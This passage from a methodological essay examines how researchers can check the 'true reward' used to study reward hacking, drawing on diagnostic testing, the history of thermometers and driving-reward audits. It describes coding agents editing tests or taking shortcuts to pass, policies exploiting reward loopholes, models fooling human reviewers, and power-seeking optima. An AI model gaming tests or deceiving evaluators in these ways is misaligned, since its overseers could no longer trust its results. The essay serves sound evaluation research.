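Now suppose the two tests tend to miss the same patients, perhaps because both need many bacteria in the sample. With a moderate correlation of 0.4 among the patients, the new test finds 96 of the 100 whom blood culture found, and only 64 of the 100 whom it missed. The new test still finds 160 of the 200 patients, but its sensitivity now looks like 96%. Storey and colleagues make the same comparison with a second standard, an imaginary test B with a sensitivity and specificity of 85%:

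| Standard | Mistakes | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | None | 80% | 90% |
| Blood culture | Unrelated | 80% | 82.2% |
| Blood culture | Shared | 96% | 84.0% |
| Test B | Unrelated | 51.0% | 87.0% |
| Test B | Strongly shared | 78.6% | 98.3% |

Test B is right about more of the sick patients than blood culture is, but it makes the new test look much worse when the mistakes of Test B and the new test are unrelated. Test B's positives include 120 healthy people, and the new test appears to miss nearly all of them.

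Shared mistakes can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second test detects 90% of typhoid patients and its mistakes are independent of blood culture's. Measured against blood culture, its sensitivity appears to be 90%, so it ranks below the test that actually detects 80% but appears to detect 96%.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, reports the same pattern for classifiers in general. Mistakes in the standard commonly make accuracy look too low when they are independent of the classifier's mistakes, and too high when the two are strongly correlated. In an extreme case, a classifier choosing between two labels is right half the time, and the standard is wrong on 30% of cases, all of which the classifier also gets wrong. Two wrong answers always agree when there are only two labels, so the classifier matches the standard on those 30% as well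 as on the 50% it gets right, and it appears to be 80% accurate. If the mistakes were unrelated, it would match the standard on only half the cases.

Medical researchers can sometimes correct for a poor standard. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two correction methods, both of which require the standard's sensitivity and specificity. An experimenter would need to know U to calculate these for T.

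### Shared mistakes in research on reward hacking

A detector and its labels can share mistakes if both rely on the same evidence. In *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 labelled most of 173,561 attempts at programming problems. Its input included a structured comparison of the original tests with the coding agent's final version, and some of the detectors use features from the same comparison. An outside annotator, with help from a language model, checked a sample of 305 attempts and agreed with 97.0% of the labels. In five of the nine disagreements, the agent had edited the tests in a way that the annotator didn't consider a shortcut. If GPT-5.4 labels such edits as cheating too readily, a detector that reacts to edited tests will be scored as correct when it makes the same mistake.

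Small differences between detectors are therefore hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues' best detector that needs no extra run of the language model had an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.993 for a rival. The statistical interval for the lead runs from 0.001 to 0.008, but it was calculated as if every label were correct. Random labeling mistakes wouldn't reverse the order, but mistakes that the labels share with the leading detector could, and a few of them might account for such a small lead.

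The definition of hacking made a clearer difference. Jiang and colleagues used two sets of labels. In one, every attempted shortcut counts as hacking, including those that fail. In the other, only shortcuts that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones count. They compared a detector that reads the coding model's internal states as it processes the finished files with a probe that reads those states after asking whether the model responded truthfully:

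| What counts as hacking | Detector that reads the finished files | Probe that asks about truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempted shortcut | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| Successful shortcuts only | 0.969 | 0.990 |

The interval for the difference excludes zero in both rows. This reversal can occur even if every label is correct. The first row is relevant if U is to stop models from trying to cheat, and the second if U is to prevent false passes.

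Jiang and colleagues' first round of labelling missed some hacking because they sent GPT-5.4 only the attempts that had passed the visible tests or changed them. When they examined the rest, they found failed shortcuts, and labelling every attempt added 8,413 cases of hacking, about a quarter of the final total. A detector that also missed failed shortcuts would have looked better on the early labels than on the final ones.

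Shared mistakes can also affect methods that train policies. The gold judge of short stories may have favoured one recipe because the judge and the proxies came from the same model family. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* links training and evaluation by design. Its method learns a correction to a faulty proxy reward from preferences that a program simulates using T, and the researchers score the resulting policies on the same T.

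If T equals U plus an error, preferences generated from T contain that error too. As the corrected reward comes to resemble T, training on it can increase the error, and the increase is counted as an improvement in the final score. Keeping T out of training normally protects experiments from this. That protection is lost here because the policy never trains on T itself, but it does train on an approximation of T learned from those preferences.

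How much this affects a comparison depends on the other method. Several of the other methods also learn from preferences generated by T, so they have the same advantage. Another method, which follows Laidlaw and colleagues, penalises departures from a reference policy and uses no preferences. The repair method outperformed it, but part of that lead could come from learning the errors in T.

Simulated preferences are standard in such research because collecting this many from experts would cost too much. The researchers also tested their method with noisier preferences. The noise imitates people who sometimes choose carelessly, but not a patient who cares about something missing from T. Scoring policies with T can still reveal differences between T and the repaired reward. For example, with extended training in the insulin simulator, the policy's true reward eventually got worse. But scoring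 with T can't reveal an omission that the repaired reward inherited from T.

### Sharp falls and the scale of T

How sharply T falls in a phase transition depends partly on the scale of T. In this invented example, each network is ten times as large as the one before, and the car it controls waits twice as long on the ramp:

| Network | Wait in seconds | T = minus the wait | T = minus the number of doublings | T = share of cars that merge within a minute |
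|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 20 | −20 | −1 | 100% |
| 3 | 40 | −40 | −2 | 100% |
| 4 | 80 | −80 | −3 | 0% |
| 5 | 160 | −160 | −4 | 0% |

With the first version of T, the decline accelerates. With the second, it is linear and easy to extrapolate. With the third, T stays at 100% and then collapses, although the car's behaviour changes as steadily as before.

Researchers had the same argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and noted that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from small models. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of measure. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their case that a pass-or-fail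 score can jump while the underlying probability of a correct answer rises smoothly. For example, if a model has to get ten words right in a row and gets each one right with probability $p$, its chance of success is $p^{10}$. Raising $p$ from 0.5 to 0.7 increases this chance from 0.1% to only 3%, but raising $p$ by another 0.2, to 0.9, increases it to 35%.

Later work found jumps that this argument doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice benchmarks with continuous measures, including the probability the model gave the correct answer. Performance still improved only after the model's training loss, its error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which models learned facts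 from invented biographies mixed with web text. Learning changed suddenly with model size and with the share of biographies, and both changes also appeared in a continuous measure of error.

The survey also cites Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that an accuracy curve alone, smooth or abrupt, can't show whether an ability is emergent. They want researchers to identify the mechanism inside the network. A phase transition in a simulator is easier to check, because researchers can watch what the policy does.

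The highway merging result passes this check because stopping on the ramp is plainly different from merging. Rescaling each policy's average true reward can make the fall in T look steeper or gentler, but T still falls as long as higher values stay higher. Rescaling each trip before averaging can reverse a ranking, as squaring the trip times did in an earlier example. Neither kind of rescaling changes the fact that the car stops on the ramp.

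The epidemic result is less clear, because tightening restrictions earlier is only a difference of degree. If the political term follows the formula given earlier, there is no penalty for tightening by one level once the virus has affected 0.5% of the population. If that share doubles every week, the penalty is 2.5 points for tightening one week before it reaches 0.5%, 5.6 for two weeks before, and 7.7 for three. A gradual shift towards earlier restrictions would therefore leave the political penalty at zero until the policy crossed the threshold, and then raise it steeply. The sharp fall in T may partly reflect this threshold, so it is weaker evidence that the behaviour itself changed suddenly.

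### Which conclusions survive

The effect of an error in T depends on the kind of conclusion:

| Conclusion | With a flawed T | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training on P can lower a second reward function | Survives | The claim doesn't depend on U |
| A policy with a very large fall in T is worse for people | Usually survives | The change in the error would have to outweigh a large loss, and people can often check the behaviour |
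| A policy with a slight fall in T is worse for people | Fails without further evidence | A small error is enough to reverse it |
| A policy is harmless because T did not fall | Fails if P and T may share an omission or loophole | T doesn't register the damage |
| A certain share of proxies leads to hacking | Weakens | False alarms and missed cases both change the count |
| One detector is better than another | Survives random label mistakes in a large benchmark | Fails if one detector shares the labels' mistakes, or if a few labels decide the result |
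| A detector has a certain AUROC | Weakens | Random mistakes usually lower it, and shared ones can raise it |
| A method recovers a hidden reward from preferences | Survives | The hidden reward is T, whatever its flaws |
| The same method recovers what people want | Weakens | The preferences contain the errors in T |
| Larger networks behave in a different way | Survives | Anyone can watch the behaviour |
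| The harm to people appears suddenly | Fails if only the curve of T supports it | The scale of T can create or hide a jump |

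## How to check a true reward without a truer one

People measured temperature long before they had a thermometer they had reason to trust. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, describes how they did it in *Inventing Temperature* (2004) and calls the difficulty they faced the problem of nomic measurement. NYU's course notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, break the problem into four steps. Someone wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature. They can't observe X directly, so they infer it from something they can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The inference needs a law, X = f(Y). But testing the law requires knowing X as well as Y, and X is what they are trying to find out.

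An experimenter with a true reward is in the same position. T is the reading and U is what it should track, but nobody can plot T against U.

### Choosing between thermometers

The liquid in a thermometer greatly affects its readings. Suppose mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

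In 1772, De Luc tested which liquid worked best in a thermometer by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On his scale, water boils at 80 degrees. When the calculated temperature was 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But his calculation assumed that water always needs the same amount of heat to warm by one degree, which rival theories of heat contradicted. Dalton's theory implied that the mixture was hotter than De Luc had calculated, and Haüy's implied that it was colder.

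Regnault's test, published in 1847, needed far less theory. If one kind of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that kind must at least agree with each other, which Regnault's test called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed the test, because when an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to 340, so Regnault adopted air for high temperatures. He even used mercury thermometers inside the apparatus, for a correction so small that their errors hardly mattered.

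An experimenter can test T for comparability by changing something that shouldn't matter to anyone, such as the random seed, the simulator's time step, or the order in which a judge reads two stories. If the verdict changes, T is faulty, whatever U is. If the verdict stays the same, T may still be wrong, because a formula that ignores safety can pass this test.

Comparability isn't always decisive, because two kinds of thermometer might each be self-consistent and still give different readings. The test also assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real property has only one value in a given situation. U may not have a single value where the people affected want different things, so two graders can disagree there without either being wrong.

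### Better standards from imperfect ones

Chang calls the longer process of improvement epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast's notes to an interview with Chang describe it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct that position.

Chang's *Inventing Temperature* illustrates this with a problem Fahrenheit had. He wanted to measure the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the mixing vessel's own temperature affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the mixture's temperature, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, setting the vessel to that reading and repeating the experiment.

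Suppose the vessel accounts for a tenth of the total heat capacity, and the mixture would settle at 60 degrees without it. A vessel that starts at 50 gives a reading of 59, one that starts at 59 gives 59.9, and one that starts at 59.9 gives 59.99. The readings approach 60 without anyone having to know the answer in advance. However, repetition removes only the error from the vessel. If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the readings settle at 62.

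A standard can also help expose its own faults. Chang compares this to seeing well enough through scratched glasses to notice the scratches. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model's failures on the benchmark led the engineers to tasks with broken tests.

Chang doesn't think anyone can judge such progress by how close it comes to the truth, because truth isn't a usable criterion. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that some agreement between methods does tell us about the world. In the early twentieth century, Perrin estimated Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random motion of particles in a fluid. Millikan's experiments with charged oil drops led to a similar value, although he treated that random motion only as a source of noise. The two methods relied on different assumptions,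 so errors in both would be unlikely to produce similar values.

Two graders who each pick the better of two policies provide weaker evidence, because they would agree half the time by guessing. The value of their agreement also depends on how their mistakes are related. Suppose each grader is wrong about 20% of the pairs:

| How their mistakes are related | Pairs on which they agree | Share of those on which both are wrong |
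|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 68% | 5.9% |
| Correlated at 0.5 | 84% | 14.3% |
| Identical | 100% | 20% |

When graders share more mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A second standard therefore helps most when its faults are different from T's.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have this problem with quantities that are harder to define than temperature. A questionnaire can give consistent scores without anyone knowing what it measures. Psychologists call their representation of an attribute, such as anxiety, a "construct", and they call methods of showing that scores reflect it "construct validation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes one such method, checking whether different procedures for measuring the same attribute give consistent results. It also reports Denny Borsboom's stricter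 requirement that the attribute exist and that differences in it cause the differences in the scores.

The 2026 audits of SWE-bench by OpenAI and METR show how AI evaluations can fall short of these requirements. The model passed a hidden test by recalling Django's release notes, so its score depended partly on memory and not just on programming skill. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, which means that two procedures for judging the same patches gave very different results.

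Validation also requires a theory of the attribute. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova objects that researchers who measure happiness often avoid such theorising and appeal to their respondents' everyday beliefs instead. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* points out that the comparison with thermometers is limited, because people can standardise the meaning of temperature but not the meaning of quality of life. If T stands for something like patients' well-being, experimenters may have to keep revising T for as long as they use it.

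### Comparing outcomes on paper

The easiest practical check requires no training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars, examining ten in detail.

One of these checks is to choose two runs that people would rank without hesitation and compute the return of each. One such comparison was between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which this could be calculated, seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

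Another check works out the accident rate that a reward accepts. Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing an intersection gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step of 0.2 seconds. Suppose a successful crossing takes 4 seconds, a crash happens after 2, and a parked car runs out of time after 20. The returns are

$$G_{\text{success}}=1-20(0.01)=0.8$$

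$$G_{\text{crash}}=-10-10(0.01)=-10.1$$

$$G_{\text{parked}}=-100(0.01)=-1$$

This reward does rank parking above crashing. But if a car crosses safely with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, driving and staying parked have the same expected return when

$$0.8\,p-10.1\,(1-p)=-1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{9.1}{10.9}\approx0.835$$

The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one crossing in six. At that rate, the car completes about 5.1 crossings per collision, plus half of the one on which it crashes. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes about once every 110 metres.

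The result depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as the time limit. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds in scenarios where something blocks the car's view. With that limit and everything else unchanged, the parked car's return is −3, and a car that collides every 47 metres scores just as well. Under the 20-second limit, the collision penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 90,000 before a car had to drive 1,000 kilometres between collisions to match the parked car's return.

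None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest, from the LeTS-Drive system, would allow about one collision per kilometre, around 2,000 times the estimated rate for the drunk teenager. The audit mistakenly gives the return for the LeTS-Drive crash as −515.71, which omits the part of the penalty that grows with speed. The full formula gives about −2,342, the value that produces the published distance of 1.02 kilometres.

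The light collision penalties in these rewards may be excusable, because an agent that drives badly may respond to a heavy penalty by learning never to move. That excuse doesn't apply to T, since the policies under study learn from P instead.

Comparing outcomes can also expose a flaw in a reward term that sounds sensible. Suppose T rewards the share of the route that a car completes. A service that always drops passengers off halfway then scores the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. The researchers write that they would prefer the second service for their own commutes.

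These calculations take hours rather than weeks, and they reveal badly chosen weights. In the epidemic simulator, for example, they show that the reward can penalize one early tightening of restrictions as much as 100 days of the strictest lockdown, and a health official can judge that weighting without reading any code. But the calculations work only for outcomes that someone thinks of comparing, so a designer who never imagined a car parked on the ramp wouldn't calculate its return.

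### Training on T to look for exploits

An experimenter can check the true reward, T, by training several policies on T itself, preferably for longer than any policy in the main experiment, and watching what they do. Training can turn up behaviour that nobody imagined. The experimenter has to watch the policies because their scores on T can't reveal a loophole in T.

Strange behaviour may come from a loophole or from poor learning. To tell them apart, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests comparing the return of the run with the return of the same run changed just enough to remove the bad behaviour. If the original run scores higher, T probably has a loophole. With the faulty timer that ignores unfinished trips, a run in which the car parks would score higher than the same run changed so that the car merges.

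Finding no loopholes is only limited evidence that there are none. If a loophole turns up in a fraction $q$ of training runs, the probability that it turns up in none of $n$ independent runs is $(1-q)^n$. Twenty clean runs are too few to rule out, with 95% confidence, a loophole that turns up in one run in eight. Omissions are harder to detect, because the person watching has to notice that something is missing. The check also takes a lot of compute, since each run needs at least as much as a run of the main experiment.

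The results can still be valid if T has a loophole, because the policies under study trained on P and may never have used it. The experimenter should check whether they did. A baseline trained on T is more likely to have exploited the loophole, and if it did, its score is no guide to good performance.

If an experimenter keeps patching T until the trained policies look right, T may favour the learning algorithm it was tuned on in later comparisons, and it may fail in other settings. All eight research teams that explained their methods to the driving researchers had tuned their rewards this way. The driving researchers accept a revision when the behaviour has changed the designer's understanding of the task. After such a revision, the experimenter should hold T fixed again and rescore every policy.

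### Scoring by a second standard

In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compare the trained policies' responses with those of the base policy. They ran each method with five random seeds:

| | Chi-squared penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Median gold score | 16.94 | 16.81 |
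| Standard deviation of gold score | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Median win rate against the base policy | 52.83% | 51.50% |
| Range of win rates | 51.98% to 53.98% | 11.93% to 53.75% |

The gold scores and GPT-4o-mini win rates both put the chi-squared penalty slightly ahead, but they differ sharply on one policy trained with the KL penalty. That policy won only 11.93% of its comparisons with the base policy, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. If the gold scores and win rates describe the same five runs, a median gold score of 16.81 and a standard deviation of 0.27 mean that no run can have scored below about 16.1. The failed policy's gold score was therefore at worst slightly below the base policy's 16.37, and far above the 9.16 of a policy trained without any penalty. The gold scores alone would have shown the failure only as a somewhat larger spread.

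The experimenter can use this disagreement to choose which responses to read, though it doesn't show which judge was right. It also changes the main finding, because the second judge's scores support the claim that the chi-squared penalty is more reliable more strongly than the claim that it usually produces better responses.

Adding another language model as a judge is easy, but it may share the gold model's faults, such as overrating long answers. The check is more informative when the two measures tend to fail in different ways. For example, California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report both collisions and how far the cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automated system switches off or a safety driver takes over. A cautious driver who takes over often reduces the distance per disengagement but may prevent collisions, so the two measures together are more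 informative than either alone.

The second standard can also cast doubt on the main result. When Raychev and colleagues tried another judge on their short stories, it chose the gold judge's favoured recipe in only 42 of 80 comparisons.

### Trying a family of true rewards

If people disagree about the weights in T, an experimenter can test a range of them. When T is a weighted sum, the change from the base policy to the trained policy is also a weighted sum:

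$$\Delta T=w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2+\dots+w_k\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in one component, such as commute time. Suppose a trained policy gains 3 points on commute time and 1 on emissions but loses 2 on safety. If commute time has a weight of 1, emissions a weight of $e$ and safety a weight of $s$, then $\Delta T=3+e-2s$. Suppose also that the people concerned would accept any $e$ from 0 to 1 and any $s$ from 0.5 to 2. Because the formula is linear, its highest and lowest values occur at the extremes of these ranges:

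| | $e=0$ | $e=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s=0.5$ | 2 | 3 |
| $s=2$ | −1 | 0 |

The policy improves T for every $s$ below 1.5. Above that, whether it improves T depends on $e$. This analysis takes almost no extra work because the simulator already computes each component, but readers can't do it when a paper publishes only the total.

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) trains agents with a broader family of objectives, rewarding them for completing a task and penalizing them for changing their ability to complete a range of auxiliary tasks. Even with randomly generated auxiliary objectives, the agents behaved cautiously and still did their task well. The penalty discourages side effects such as spilling paint in a factory, which interferes with the many objectives that involve a clean floor. An agent that can still achieve a wide range of random goals can probably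 still achieve the correct one.

An experimenter could apply the same idea to a finished policy by asking how well a new agent could do under each objective, starting from the situation the policy leaves behind. The family could include an objective $R$ and its negation. No policy can have a high return on both, since $J_{-R}(\pi)=-J_R(\pi)$, but a policy can leave both achievable. In the gridworld with the box, if an agent leaves the box in the open, a later agent can either push it into a corner or keep it out of one. Once the box is in a corner, the later agent can achieve only the first goal.

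Success under such a family is evidence that the policy did little irreversible damage, but not that it did anything useful, because a robot that never moves can also leave most options open. A high score could even be a bad sign. Turner proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that seeks power by staying alive and keeping its options open. An agent that gathered resources for itself might therefore score well under most of the family. Turner's penalty for changes in ability suggests counting large gains as a warning, along with large losses.

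Testing a finished policy in this way takes far more compute than changing weights, because it requires training a new agent for each objective. Neither method can reveal a feature that every member of the family omits. Inverse reward design has the same weakness.

### Asking people who can't see the scores

People can notice things that no formula in the experiment covers, but they need to judge independently of T. The experimenter can show them runs from the base and trained policies in random order, without scores or method names, and ask which they prefer and why. Their reasons may reveal an omission that their preferences alone would not.

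The choice of reviewers matters when the dispute is about values. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* lists passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents and regulators among the people with an interest in how a car drives. Some of them know things that others would miss: passengers can be frightened when a driver brakes late, even if the stop turns out to be safe. The paper warns that surveys can be biased and suggests observing whether passengers use the service again.

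For the insulin simulator, the reviewers could include patients, doctors and the people who pay for treatment. If reviewers mostly agree within each group but the groups disagree with each other, the groups probably have different values, and recruiting more reviewers won't resolve the disagreement. The paper should then report each group's judgements separately instead of averaging them.

This check takes a lot of reviewer time. Distinguishing a real preference of 60% from an even split takes about 200 independent comparisons, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the preference. Reviewers also miss rare events that don't occur in the runs they see. Wen and colleagues found that a persuasive model can fool them.

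### Using tasks with an exact goal

An experimenter can avoid much of the problem by choosing a task that defines success exactly, such as the arithmetic puzzle that Khalifa and colleagues used. If the checking program has no bugs, T and U match for that task, so when a detector or a language-model judge disagrees with T, the detector or judge is wrong. Scoring also takes little compute, but suitable tasks are hard to find.

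Exact tasks are less realistic. They resemble the two fixed points of a thermometer, where the reading is correct by definition. Mercury and water thermometers agree at 0 and 100, but differ by 24 degrees when the mercury one reads 50. Similarly, two training methods that both prevent cheating on arithmetic may perform very differently on essays, where nobody can write an exact T. Using several kinds of exact task would help show whether a result depends on the kind of task, but not what happens when the goal itself is vague.

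### What to report about a true reward

Readers can apply few of these checks unless the paper describes T fully. Only one of the ten driving papers that the researchers examined in detail fully specified its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending a run. These details affect what a reward measures. In the intersection example, halving the time step without changing the penalty per step would double the total penalty for the same wait.

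A paper could give the most useful information in a short table. For the highway merging experiment, it might cover these points:

| What to report | Example for the merging task |
|---|---|
| The complete formula and the settings it depends on | How T counts a car that hasn't arrived when the run ends |
| Whose interests T represents | A mean over vehicles, which counts a full bus the same as a car with one person |
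| Known omissions | Fairness between drivers, and the effects on people who live nearby |
| The trade-offs that the weights imply | How much extra commute time T accepts for a given reduction in acceleration |
| The result for each component | Commute time and acceleration, separately, for every policy |
| Attempts to exploit T | How many policies the experimenters trained on T, how many runs they watched and what they saw |
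| Results under another standard | The longest commute, or the verdicts of drivers who watched the runs without seeing scores |
| Changes to T during the project | The reason for each change, with the main results under both versions |

The abstract should also name the quantity, as in "mean commute time increased." If it says only that "the true reward fell," readers have to accept the experimenter's choice of T before they have seen it.
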